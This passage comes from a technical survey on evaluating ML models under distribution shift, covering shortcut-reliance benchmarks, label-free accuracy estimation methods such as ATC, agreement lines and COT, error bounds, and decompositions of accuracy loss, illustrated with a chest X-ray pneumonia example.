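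One study ranked question-answering models by accuracy on five OOD datasets and, separately, by reliance on five shortcuts. One shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. Another is to pick any name or date of the type the question asks for. To measure reliance, the study followed a method from Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), which splits the in-distribution validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculates the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

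The table uses Kendall's τ to show how well each dataset's ranking of models matched the ranking by average shortcut reliance. τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column gives the average drop for a model trained on that dataset instead of SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
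| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD validation set (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much worse indicators of shortcut reliance than scores on the ordinary ID test. Even on a dataset with good overall agreement, the top-scoring model could fail to be the one least reliant on shortcuts. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts. Averaging all the OOD datasets gave a τ of 0.76, no better than using AdversarialQA alone.

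Štefánik and colleagues give part of the explanation in the last column. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD, so these datasets apparently contain the same shortcuts. A model could use them and still score well OOD. Yet TriviaQA had the best agreement, so sharing a shortcut with the training data does not always spoil a dataset's ranking of models, perhaps because stronger models are better at everything and need shortcuts less. For SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of text, affected the scores more than the shortcuts did.

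The study compares few models, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 means little, but the low values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are more informative. The ID test may also have a built-in advantage because the shortcut measure uses the same SQuAD questions. The ranking covers only five known shortcuts, so a dataset that scores poorly on them might still expose another one.

For large vision-language models, evaluators usually know neither the training data nor the shortcuts in it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from a model's mistakes instead. Of 55,911 questions about images, GPT-4o answered 11,225 incorrectly. GPT-4o then proposed shortcuts that might explain its errors, which narrowed the set to 1,717 questions, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In one example, a photograph shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which might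 lead a model to answer that it is raining.

To check each explanation, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 shortcuts, each with its original question and the ten synthetic images with the feature.

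On the original questions, the best of the 15 models tested scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best score on the synthetic images was 51.5%, and the models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe newer ones.

The low scores on the original questions are partly due to selection, because GPT-4o had failed every one of them. The comparison between images with and without the feature is more informative but noisy. If a model were right half the time whether or not the feature was present, a gap of 30 points between two sets of ten images would occur by chance about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 shortcuts may therefore be false alarms, and testing each on a second batch of images would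 identify them.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the synthetic images for some shortcuts and tested it on the original questions for other shortcuts. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%. One possible reason is that the obvious answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning data, so the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers instead of examining the image more carefully. A benchmark that contains only misleading cues cannot distinguish between these two behaviors, so it should also include questions where the cue points to the right answer, such as an umbrella in a scene where it is raining.

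### What a well-specified benchmark should report

A benchmark for shortcuts should name the shortcut and report how strongly it predicts the label in the training data and in the test data. It should then report accuracy separately for cases where the shortcut points to the right answer and cases where it misleads. For the chest tubes, the results might look like this:

| | Tube visible | No tube |
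|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 96% | 62% |
| No collapsed lung | 70% | 95% |

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a collapsed lung, and having or lacking a chest tube matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients in each half. The model's overall accuracy is then 92.6%, but its accuracy is 66% among patients whose tube, or lack of one, is misleading. Papers should also report the number of X-rays for each combination of diagnosis and tube status, because the misleading combinations are the rarest and their accuracy estimates are the least certain.

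To separate robustness from general competence, the benchmark also needs ID and OOD accuracies for a range of ordinary models, so that readers can see where a new model falls relative to the baseline. The report should specify the transformation, the models used for the fit and their training data. If the models come from different sources, it should include an ID test for each source. Effective robustness should appear beside the OOD accuracy itself, so that nobody mistakes a weak model with a small gap for a safe one. (Agreement between models can follow a similar line, which is useful when the new data have no labels.)

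The benchmark's designers should test it on models whose use of the shortcut they control, because neither the names of the hospitals nor the size of the drop in accuracy can establish that it is valid. They could train one copy of a network on X-rays where the tube nearly always matches the diagnosis and another on a balanced set of the same size, and they should publish both scores. If the copy trained to rely on the tube scores higher, the benchmark cannot be used to claim that a model is robust to this shortcut. A similar check suggests that Indiana's X-rays are a valid test of the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues studied, since the model trained on the most unbalanced cohort had the lowest AUC there, though the estimates were imprecise.

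## Estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels

Every score discussed so far compares a model's answers with known labels. Suppose the Guangzhou hospital has 20,000 recent X-rays but no diagnoses for them. The supplier has labelled X-rays from Beijing and Shanghai, on which its pneumonia system is 90% accurate. Performance prediction estimates the system's accuracy in Guangzhou from the labelled X-rays, the unlabelled ones and the system's outputs. The main methods use confidence, agreement between models, or label proportions.

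### Confidence

A classifier assigns each possible diagnosis a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new X-rays. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on, say, 80% of the X-rays where its confidence is 80%. But networks calibrated on their training hospitals are often overconfident at other hospitals, so the estimate tends to be too high.

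Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort the X-rays into two groups:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from the original hospitals. Here it is 10%.
2. Set a threshold so that the same share of those X-rays, 10%, has a confidence below it.
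3. Find the share of new X-rays above the threshold. If 24% of the Guangzhou X-rays fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

The model can be right on an X-ray below the threshold and wrong on one above it. The estimate is exact if these two kinds of X-ray are equally common. The choice of threshold guarantees this on the original data, and ATC assumes this still holds in Guangzhou. The table shows what happens when that assumption is true and when it is false.

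| Per 1,000 X-rays | Beijing and Shanghai | Guangzhou, assumption holds | Guangzhou, misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, right | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Below threshold, wrong | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| Above threshold, right | 860 | 660 | 460 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| ATC estimate | 90% | 76% | 76% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 76% | 56% |

In the last column, a corner marker that was associated with healthy patients in Beijing and Shanghai appears on many pneumonia X-rays in Guangzhou. The model confidently misclassifies 200 more X-rays than in the previous column, but its confidence scores are the same. ATC therefore overestimates the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

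ATC's estimates reflect some of the accuracy lost to a shortcut. In the earlier example of a network that adds a lung number and a marker number, accuracy falls from 92.1% to 76.0% where the marker is uninformative and to 50.0% where it is reversed. ATC would estimate 83.6% and 79.1%. The estimates fall because the two numbers now often cancel out, which lowers the network's confidence. They do not fall far enough because the network is still confident on many X-rays where the marker number outweighs the lung number.

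If pneumonia is rare, a model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the patients who have it. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which calibrates each class separately. It can then estimate AUC and F1 (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are ill) as well as accuracy. Calibrating each class separately is useful for a rare disease, but it would not correct for a shortcut that reverses at the new hospital.

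### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when neural networks' OOD accuracy rises linearly with their ID accuracy, OOD agreement between networks also rises with ID agreement, along nearly the same line. An evaluator can check whether two models agree on an X-ray without knowing the diagnosis, so fitting the agreement line doesn't require labels from the new hospital, as fitting the accuracy line would.

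Suppose the supplier has trained several networks on the Beijing and Shanghai data. One pair agrees on 88% of X-rays from those cities and 77% of X-rays from Guangzhou, and another pair agrees on 94% and 85%. After the probit transformation, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of −0.18. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the line predicts an accuracy in Guangzhou of Φ(0.78 × 1.28 − 0.18), or about 79%. A real estimate would use many more pairs.

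The accuracy and agreement lines were very similar on several of the datasets that Baek and colleagues tested. On satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most 2 points on average. The slopes matched only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests.

The method also includes a check that needs no labels. If agreement doesn't follow a line closely, the evaluator knows not to rely on the estimate. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, agreement fit a line poorly (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), and so did accuracy.

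A good fit is less reassuring if all the networks learned the same shortcut. They will then make the same mistakes on X-rays where the marker is misleading, so agreement can remain high while accuracy falls. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by adding a general-purpose model. It combines the predictions of this model and the original one into a substitute for the missing labels, then measures how closely the original model's predictions match that substitute. A general-purpose model is less likely to have learned the marker used at the two hospitals, though it may also be worse at recognizing pneumonia.

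### Distance between label distributions

A model that fails at a new hospital may predict one diagnosis far too often. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the predicted and true proportions of labels "pseudo-label shift". They found that average confidence is a worse guide to accuracy when this shift is large. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), uses the label proportions of the original data because the true proportions at the new hospital are unknown.

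Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) assigns a label to every new X-ray, keeping the overall label proportions the same as in the original data. Within that constraint, it chooses the labels to which the model gave the highest average probability. The estimated error rate is one minus that average.

For example, suppose 30% of the original X-rays show pneumonia. Of ten new X-rays, the model gives one a 90% probability of pneumonia and the other nine 10%. Its average confidence is 90%, which implies an error rate of 10%. COT has to label three of the ten as pneumonia. The model gave eight of the ten assigned labels a probability of 90% and the other two 10%, so COT averages eight errors of 0.1 and two of 0.9 to estimate an error rate of 26%. If three of the patients really have pneumonia, the model has missed at least two of them, so its true error rate is at least 20% and COT's estimate is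 closer.

COT's error estimate is never lower than the estimate from average confidence. Lu and colleagues also describe a variant, COTT, that applies a threshold to the individual costs, and they report estimation errors up to three times smaller than those of earlier methods. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies the same idea to radar, and most of its estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate.

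COT can be badly wrong if the proportion of pneumonia cases differs between hospitals. Suppose a model trained at Mount Sinai, where the proportion is 34.2%, were perfectly accurate and fully confident in Indiana, where it is 1.0%. COT would still estimate the model's error rate at 33.2%.

### How well the methods work

In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested ten performance prediction methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

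ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
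| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | New cameras | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
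| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Ill women only | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

These three methods are among the best of the ten, and each was effective on 18 to 20 of the 29 datasets. Earlier papers relied mostly on synthetic corruptions, such as those in CIFAR-10-C, where nearly every method works. Results on NICO++ are also good, perhaps because it has little concept shift.

CelebA and CheXpert are extreme tests because Yu and colleagues used only the group on which models usually do worst. Every face in the CelebA test set is blond, and every patient in the CheXpert test set is ill. COT and COTT assume that label proportions stay about the same, so the comparison may be unfair to these methods, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The correlations are uncertain because the 30 models for each dataset come from only six combinations of architecture and pretraining.

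Having a single label in the test set does not seem to be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on PACS one category at a time, which gives test sets with a single label but no strong shortcut. The average correlation for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79. In CelebA, by contrast, most blond people in the training data are women, and ordinary models confidently misclassify blond men, which is the kind of error ATC cannot detect.

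Even a perfect correlation between estimated and true accuracy would not show the hospital how accurate a system is. Suppose three pneumonia systems are 60%, 65% and 70% accurate in Guangzhou, and a method estimates 85%, 90% and 95%. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is 25 points too high. If the hospital requires 80% accuracy, it would approve all three systems when it should reject them all. A correct ranking of the systems is more useful to a supplier that only wants to choose the best of many models.

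*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) measured the size of the errors on 11 image datasets. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which make data from different domains hard to tell apart, ATC's estimates were off by 6.7 percentage points on average. ATC overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts, whereas a method with no tendency to overestimate would do so on about half. The overestimates also tended to be larger when the models were less accurate, which is when a hospital most needs a warning.

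### Why every method needs an assumption

Two versions of the Guangzhou hospital could have identical X-rays but different correct diagnoses, so that the model is right on 90% of the X-rays in one and 60% in the other. If the labelled data from Beijing and Shanghai are also the same, any method that uses only these data, the X-rays and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both versions. That estimate will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of them. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions.

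One common assumption is that the only change is covariate shift. If every kind of X-ray in Guangzhou also occurs in the labelled data, the evaluator can then estimate accuracy by giving more weight to the kinds that are more common in Guangzhou. The assumption is not enough when a new scanner produces images unlike any in the labelled data, because there are no similar labelled images to reweight.

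Rosenfeld and Garg make a different assumption and derive an upper limit on the error rate. They start from a quantity called the disagreement discrepancy. For two classifiers f and g, it is their rate of disagreement on the new data minus their rate of disagreement on the original data:

Δ(f, g) = disagreement_new(f, g) − disagreement_original(f, g)

If y* is the true labelling rule, then a model's error rate on the new data is exactly its error rate on the original data plus Δ(f, y*). This second term is unknown without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train another classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the original data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

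error_new(f) ≤ error_original(f) + Δ(f, critic) + √((n₁ + 4n₂) ln(1/δ) / (2n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original and new examples, and the first two terms on the right are measured on those examples. Suppose the pneumonia system has an error rate of 10% on the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of original X-rays and 25% of new ones. With 5,000 X-rays of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points. The error rate in Guangzhou is then at most 36.8%, which means the system is at least 63.2% accurate.

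The critic can only use linear rules based on what the network has already learned. In effect, the method looks for the linear rule that fits the original data and would make the model least accurate in Guangzhou. It assumes that the model is at least as accurate under the true rule.

When the critic used all the network's features, the limit held on every shift but was 28 points away from the true error rate on average. A tighter version, which gives the critic only the network's final scores for each class, was 15 points away on average and held on 99% of shifts. These averages may not show the tighter version's drawback for the pneumonia system. If the network has already combined the evidence from the lungs and the marker into one score, the critic cannot separate them to find a rule based on the lungs alone.

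The assumption is clear enough that researchers can predict where the method may fail. For example, domain-adversarial training hides the differences a critic needs to find, and the tighter limit held on only 75% of shifts for models trained this way. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies another weakness. Researchers cannot maximize disagreement directly, so they train the critic to optimize a substitute. Even with unlimited data, this may not produce the critic with the largest discrepancy, so the calculated limit could be too low.

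### Mistaking the cause of a shift

Two causes can change the data in the same way but affect accuracy differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening falls, customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Alternatively, a fault in the data system may have replaced some customers' activity with zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

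They compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, so it assumes the population has changed. Their version of optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, so it assumes only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error over 30 simulations. The middle column is the error from assuming that the score has not changed.

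| What really changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was correct. When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than if the method had ignored the shift, and neither method could handle both changes together. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults, so the errors may be larger or smaller in practice. They propose looking for the cause outside the model's inputs, for instance in records of which data tables failed to load. In Guangzhou, the evaluator could check whether a run of darker X-rays began when the hospital admitted sicker patients or when someone changed the export settings.

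The size of a shift also poorly predicts its effect on accuracy. In the earlier example of a model that does better on outpatients than on inpatients, accuracy is 82.5% with equal numbers of each. It rises to 87.5% if the share of outpatients rises to 70%, but an equally large shift in the other direction, to 30% outpatients, lowers it to 77.5%.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains why a monitor without labels can raise an alarm even when accuracy hasn't fallen. If the labelling rule stays the same, the change in a model's error rate depends only on whether more or fewer inputs now fall where the model makes mistakes. Locating those mistakes requires labels, and a monitor without them responds to changes in the inputs wherever they occur. The paper studies prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which make predictions for tables of data using labelled examples supplied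 with each query. Across 14 datasets, accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5. On the dataset with the 9.4-point gain, 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm in virtually every run.

CALD, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new data while still fitting a labelled sample of the old data. If this is easy, CALD raises an alarm. In a simulation that matched harmful and harmless shifts for size, CALD rarely raised an alarm for small harmless shifts but did for larger ones. It also raised false alarms on several real datasets. Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure label shift, concept shift and engineering errors from its scope.

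### Labelling a small random sample

The hospital may not need any of these methods if it can label a few X-rays. Suppose radiologists diagnose 200 X-rays chosen at random from the 20,000, and the model is right on 152 of them, or 76%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) = 0.76 ± 0.059

so the model's accuracy on the archive is probably between 70% and 82%. This calculation does not depend on the kind of shift. It requires only that the sample is random and the new diagnoses are reliable. If Guangzhou's radiologists use a different standard for pneumonia, the sample will reflect this too, while a method without labels cannot detect it.

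A much smaller sample can reveal a large mistake. In the shortcut example above, ATC estimated 76% and the true accuracy was 56%. If the hospital labelled 50 X-rays and the model was right on 28, the interval would run from 42% to 70%, which excludes ATC's estimate.

In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 6.7 points on average. A random sample of about 26 labelled X-rays would give the same average error if the model's true accuracy is 76%, and about 36 would be enough whatever the true accuracy. This comparison is rough because those experiments did not include chest X-rays, but it suggests that a radiologist could label enough X-rays in an afternoon to match ATC's average error, without ATC's tendency to overestimate accuracy.

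Small samples are much less useful for rare conditions. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, 200 random X-rays will contain about two cases, too few to estimate what share the model misses. To find 30 cases, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 X-rays. Even then, if the model caught 27 of the 30, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 74% to 97%. The hospital can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the X-rays that the model flags and weighting the results to correct for this. It still has to sample the unflagged X-rays, because the missed cases are there.

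In some applications, labels cannot be obtained before the decision has to be made. Leest and colleagues give the example of loans, where a borrower may default months after the lender approves the application. Accuracy estimates that don't need labels are also useful for deciding which of a supplier's hundreds of sites to check first, and for monitoring after release.

The two approaches can be combined. For example, the hospital could label 100 X-rays from above ATC's threshold and 100 from below it to test whether confident errors and unconfident correct answers are equally common. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a model to predict accuracy from descriptions of earlier shifts, then adjusts it with a small set of reference data from the new setting when available. Researchers should compare such methods with estimates from a simple random sample of the same size, since the labels alone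 may provide most of the benefit.

### Methods that know when not to answer

A more useful method would specify which shifts it covers and give no estimate when its assumption appears to be false. Some existing methods do part of this. Baek and colleagues check how well the agreement line fits. Rosenfeld and Garg calculate a validity score from how easily the critic learns to match the model on the original data, which is roughly related to how tight the limit is. Leest and colleagues use records of the data system to identify what changed.

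No check that uses only the images and the model's outputs can catch every case where the method's assumption fails. Any such check would give the same result for both imaginary versions of the Guangzhou hospital, even if the assumption held in only one. A reliable method therefore needs outside information, such as a few labels, maintenance records, or knowledge that both hospitals use the same diagnostic standard.

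Researchers could use the trained models in ODP-Bench to test a method for estimating accuracy without labels, but they should measure its errors in percentage points instead of using rank correlations. The developers would specify in advance which shifts the method covers and when it declines to answer. For each new dataset, the method would then either give a 95% interval for the model's accuracy or decline. The test should include shortcuts whose correlation with the label reverses, changes in label proportions and new labelling standards, including some shifts outside the method's stated coverage.

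The method would succeed if about 95% of its intervals contained the true accuracy, both overall and for each kind of shift it claims to cover, and if it declined to answer in most cases where its interval would have been wrong. A method could meet both conditions by almost never answering or by giving very wide intervals, so researchers should also report how often it answers and how wide its intervals are. For a hospital, the intervals would need to be narrower than those its radiologists could get by labeling 50 or 100 X-rays.

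## Finding the inputs and shifts on which a model fails

An accuracy figure for Guangzhou does not show why the pneumonia system does worse there, or which patients it does worse on. Suppose radiologists have labelled samples from all three cities, and the system's error rate is 10% in Beijing and Shanghai and 22% in Guangzhou. The supplier could reweight its existing training data, pay for new labels, or record more information about each patient. Which of these would help depends on what caused the extra 12 percentage points of error.

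### Splitting a loss into its causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, present a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which splits such a loss into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift. To measure concept shift, it has to compare error rates on the same kinds of input in both settings. This is impossible for a scanner that exists only in Guangzhou, because nobody knows how the model would have done on its images in Beijing. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

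s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is the frequency of input x in the training data, and q(x) is its frequency in the new setting. In the simplest case, the only recorded feature is whether the patient is an outpatient or an inpatient.

| | Share in Beijing and Shanghai | Share in Guangzhou | Shared distribution | Error in Beijing and Shanghai | Error in Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
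| Outpatients | 75% | 25% | 50% | 7% | 16% |
| Inpatients | 25% | 75% | 50% | 19% | 24% |

DISDE moves from one setting to the other in three steps, changing either the mix of patients or the error rates each time.

| Mix of patients | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing and Shanghai | Beijing and Shanghai | 10% | |
| Shared | Beijing and Shanghai | 13% | +3 |
| Shared | Guangzhou | 20% | +7 |
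| Guangzhou | Guangzhou | 22% | +2 |

The 7 points come from concept shift, since the model is wrong more often on the same kinds of patient. The other 5 come from covariate shift, with 3 from familiar kinds of patient that were already hard for the model and 2 from kinds that are more common in Guangzhou than in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between these two covariate parts can be arbitrary. The loss from concept shift also depends on the mix of patients, and would be 8 points with the Beijing and Shanghai mix or 6 with Guangzhou's. The hospital should therefore ignore small differences between the parts.

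When there are many features, the evaluator trains a classifier to guess which setting each X-ray came from. If the two samples are the same size, each Beijing or Shanghai X-ray gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from Guangzhou, and the reverse for Guangzhou X-rays. X-rays that the classifier places correctly and confidently get very little weight. Zech and colleagues found that networks can recognize a hospital almost perfectly from raw images, which leaves hardly any overlap, so the evaluator has to use coarser features, such as age and ward or the features the model has learned.

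The choice of features affects the result. If the only feature is whether a patient is an outpatient or an inpatient, a new scanner that makes outpatients' X-rays harder to read adds to the 7 points, even though the diagnostic standard has not changed. If the scanner were also a feature, some of that loss would be attributed to covariate shift.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They built the shifts themselves and then tried the remedy that the decomposition suggested.

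| Training data | Main cause found | Remedy | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; tested in Maryland | Concept shift | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under; tested on all ages | Covariate shift, mostly unfamiliar people | Add people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; tested on all ages | Covariate shift, with more of it from familiar people | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

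In the first case, the concept shift came from a missing feature, education. People in Maryland have more education on average, so people with the same remaining features had different chances of having a job in the two states. All three remedies worked, but a stricter test would also try remedies the decomposition did not suggest.

They also used DISDE to explain why domain-adversarial training did no better than ERM on satellite images taken in later years. The training reduced the loss from changes in the network's learned features, but the relation between those features and the labels became less stable, which cancelled the benefit.

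### How common concept shift is

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings built from five census and traffic datasets, each with one source of training data and one or more places or periods for testing. Among 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87% (the paper's introduction gives 80%).

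They then chose seven pairs for closer study and trained 22 kinds of model on each, with 200 configurations per kind. R² again measures how closely accuracy in the new setting follows a line.

| Prediction task | Shift | Loss in points | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
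| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy on the line was therefore weak wherever concept shift was the main cause. The last shift is artificial because Liu and colleagues found no natural shift between places that was mainly covariate shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the paper last revised in 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most common.

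These percentages describe only shifts that greatly reduced accuracy. They may also be higher for tables than for images. Liu and colleagues suggest that a census table omits many causes of a person's income, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what is needed to label it. X-rays are probably in between, since radiologists may also use a patient's symptoms and history.

### Drawing a risky region

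DISDE produces a few numbers for the whole dataset. To find the inputs with the most concept shift, Liu and colleagues go further:

1. Weight the examples from both settings towards the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Train one model on the source labels and another on the target labels.
3. Measure how far the two models' predictions differ on each example.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference. Each branch of the tree is a readable rule, and the branches with large differences form the risky region.

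With 20,000 labelled people from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico, the region for income prediction consisted mainly of college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Adding 250 labelled people from this region to the training data raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people chosen at random from there.

The region also suggested that language could be a cause, because these jobs require communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency as a feature, the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same feature did not significantly improve the result in South Dakota, so a diagnosis for one place may not apply to another. Liu and colleagues present the example as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

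The region with the most concept shift can differ from the region where the model makes the most errors. In the hospital example, the error rate rose more for outpatients (from 7% to 16%) than for inpatients (from 19% to 24%), but it is still higher for inpatients. A supplier who wants to know which labels have changed should look at outpatients first, while a hospital deciding which X-rays need a second reader should start with inpatients.

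### Weak groups in the original data

All of this requires labels from the new setting. Until those are available, the evaluator can search the original test data for groups on which the model does poorly, since a group that is small in Beijing may be large elsewhere.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid having to list the groups in advance. The evaluator chooses attributes Z, such as age and ward, and a minimum share α. The worst-subpopulation error is the highest average error of any subpopulation defined by Z that makes up at least α of the data. If μ(Z) is the expected error for patients with attributes Z, this equals

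W(α) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

This means sorting patients by μ(Z) and averaging it over the worst share α. Suppose 70% of X-rays come from outpatients, 20% from general wards and 10% from intensive care, with error rates of 2%, 6% and 24%. The average error rate is 5%. With α = 20%, the worst share contains all the intensive-care patients and an equal number from general wards, so its error rate is 15%.

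| Minimum share of patients | Worst-subpopulation error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 24% |

The evaluator can also set the highest acceptable error and find the smallest share of the population such that every subpopulation at least that large stays within the limit. With a limit of 10%, that share is 37.5%. The share is low for a model that performs well on small groups.

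Combinations of attributes can matter more than single ones. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, a model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, the evaluator could set α to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group in that age range.

The choice of Z determines how pessimistic the result is. If Z included the image and its label, the search could gather all the mistakes into one "subpopulation". A model with 5% error would then have 25% error on its worst fifth, whatever kinds of patient it had trouble with. With ordinary attributes, the evaluator observes whether each prediction was right but not μ(Z), so a second model has to estimate μ(Z) from part of the data. The final calculation uses the rest of the data and corrects for the second model's errors.

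Error rates on small groups are also hard to estimate. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for patient subgroups because the samples were small and the outcomes rare. Searching for the worst group tends to overstate its error rate. If 20 groups of 50 X-rays all have a true error rate of 10%, the highest measured rate will be 18–19% on average. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that synthetic test data reduced the largest errors in subgroup estimates. The safest check is still to measure the error rate of the apparent worst group again on new X-rays.

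Worst-subpopulation error also assumes that the error rate for each value of Z stays the same. In the DISDE example, the error rate in Beijing and Shanghai was highest for inpatients, at 19%, so no mix of their inpatients and outpatients could have a higher rate, but the error rate in Guangzhou was 22%. If concept shift is as common in medicine as in the census data, a model with a low worst-subpopulation error will often still perform poorly after a shift.

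### How large a shift would break the model

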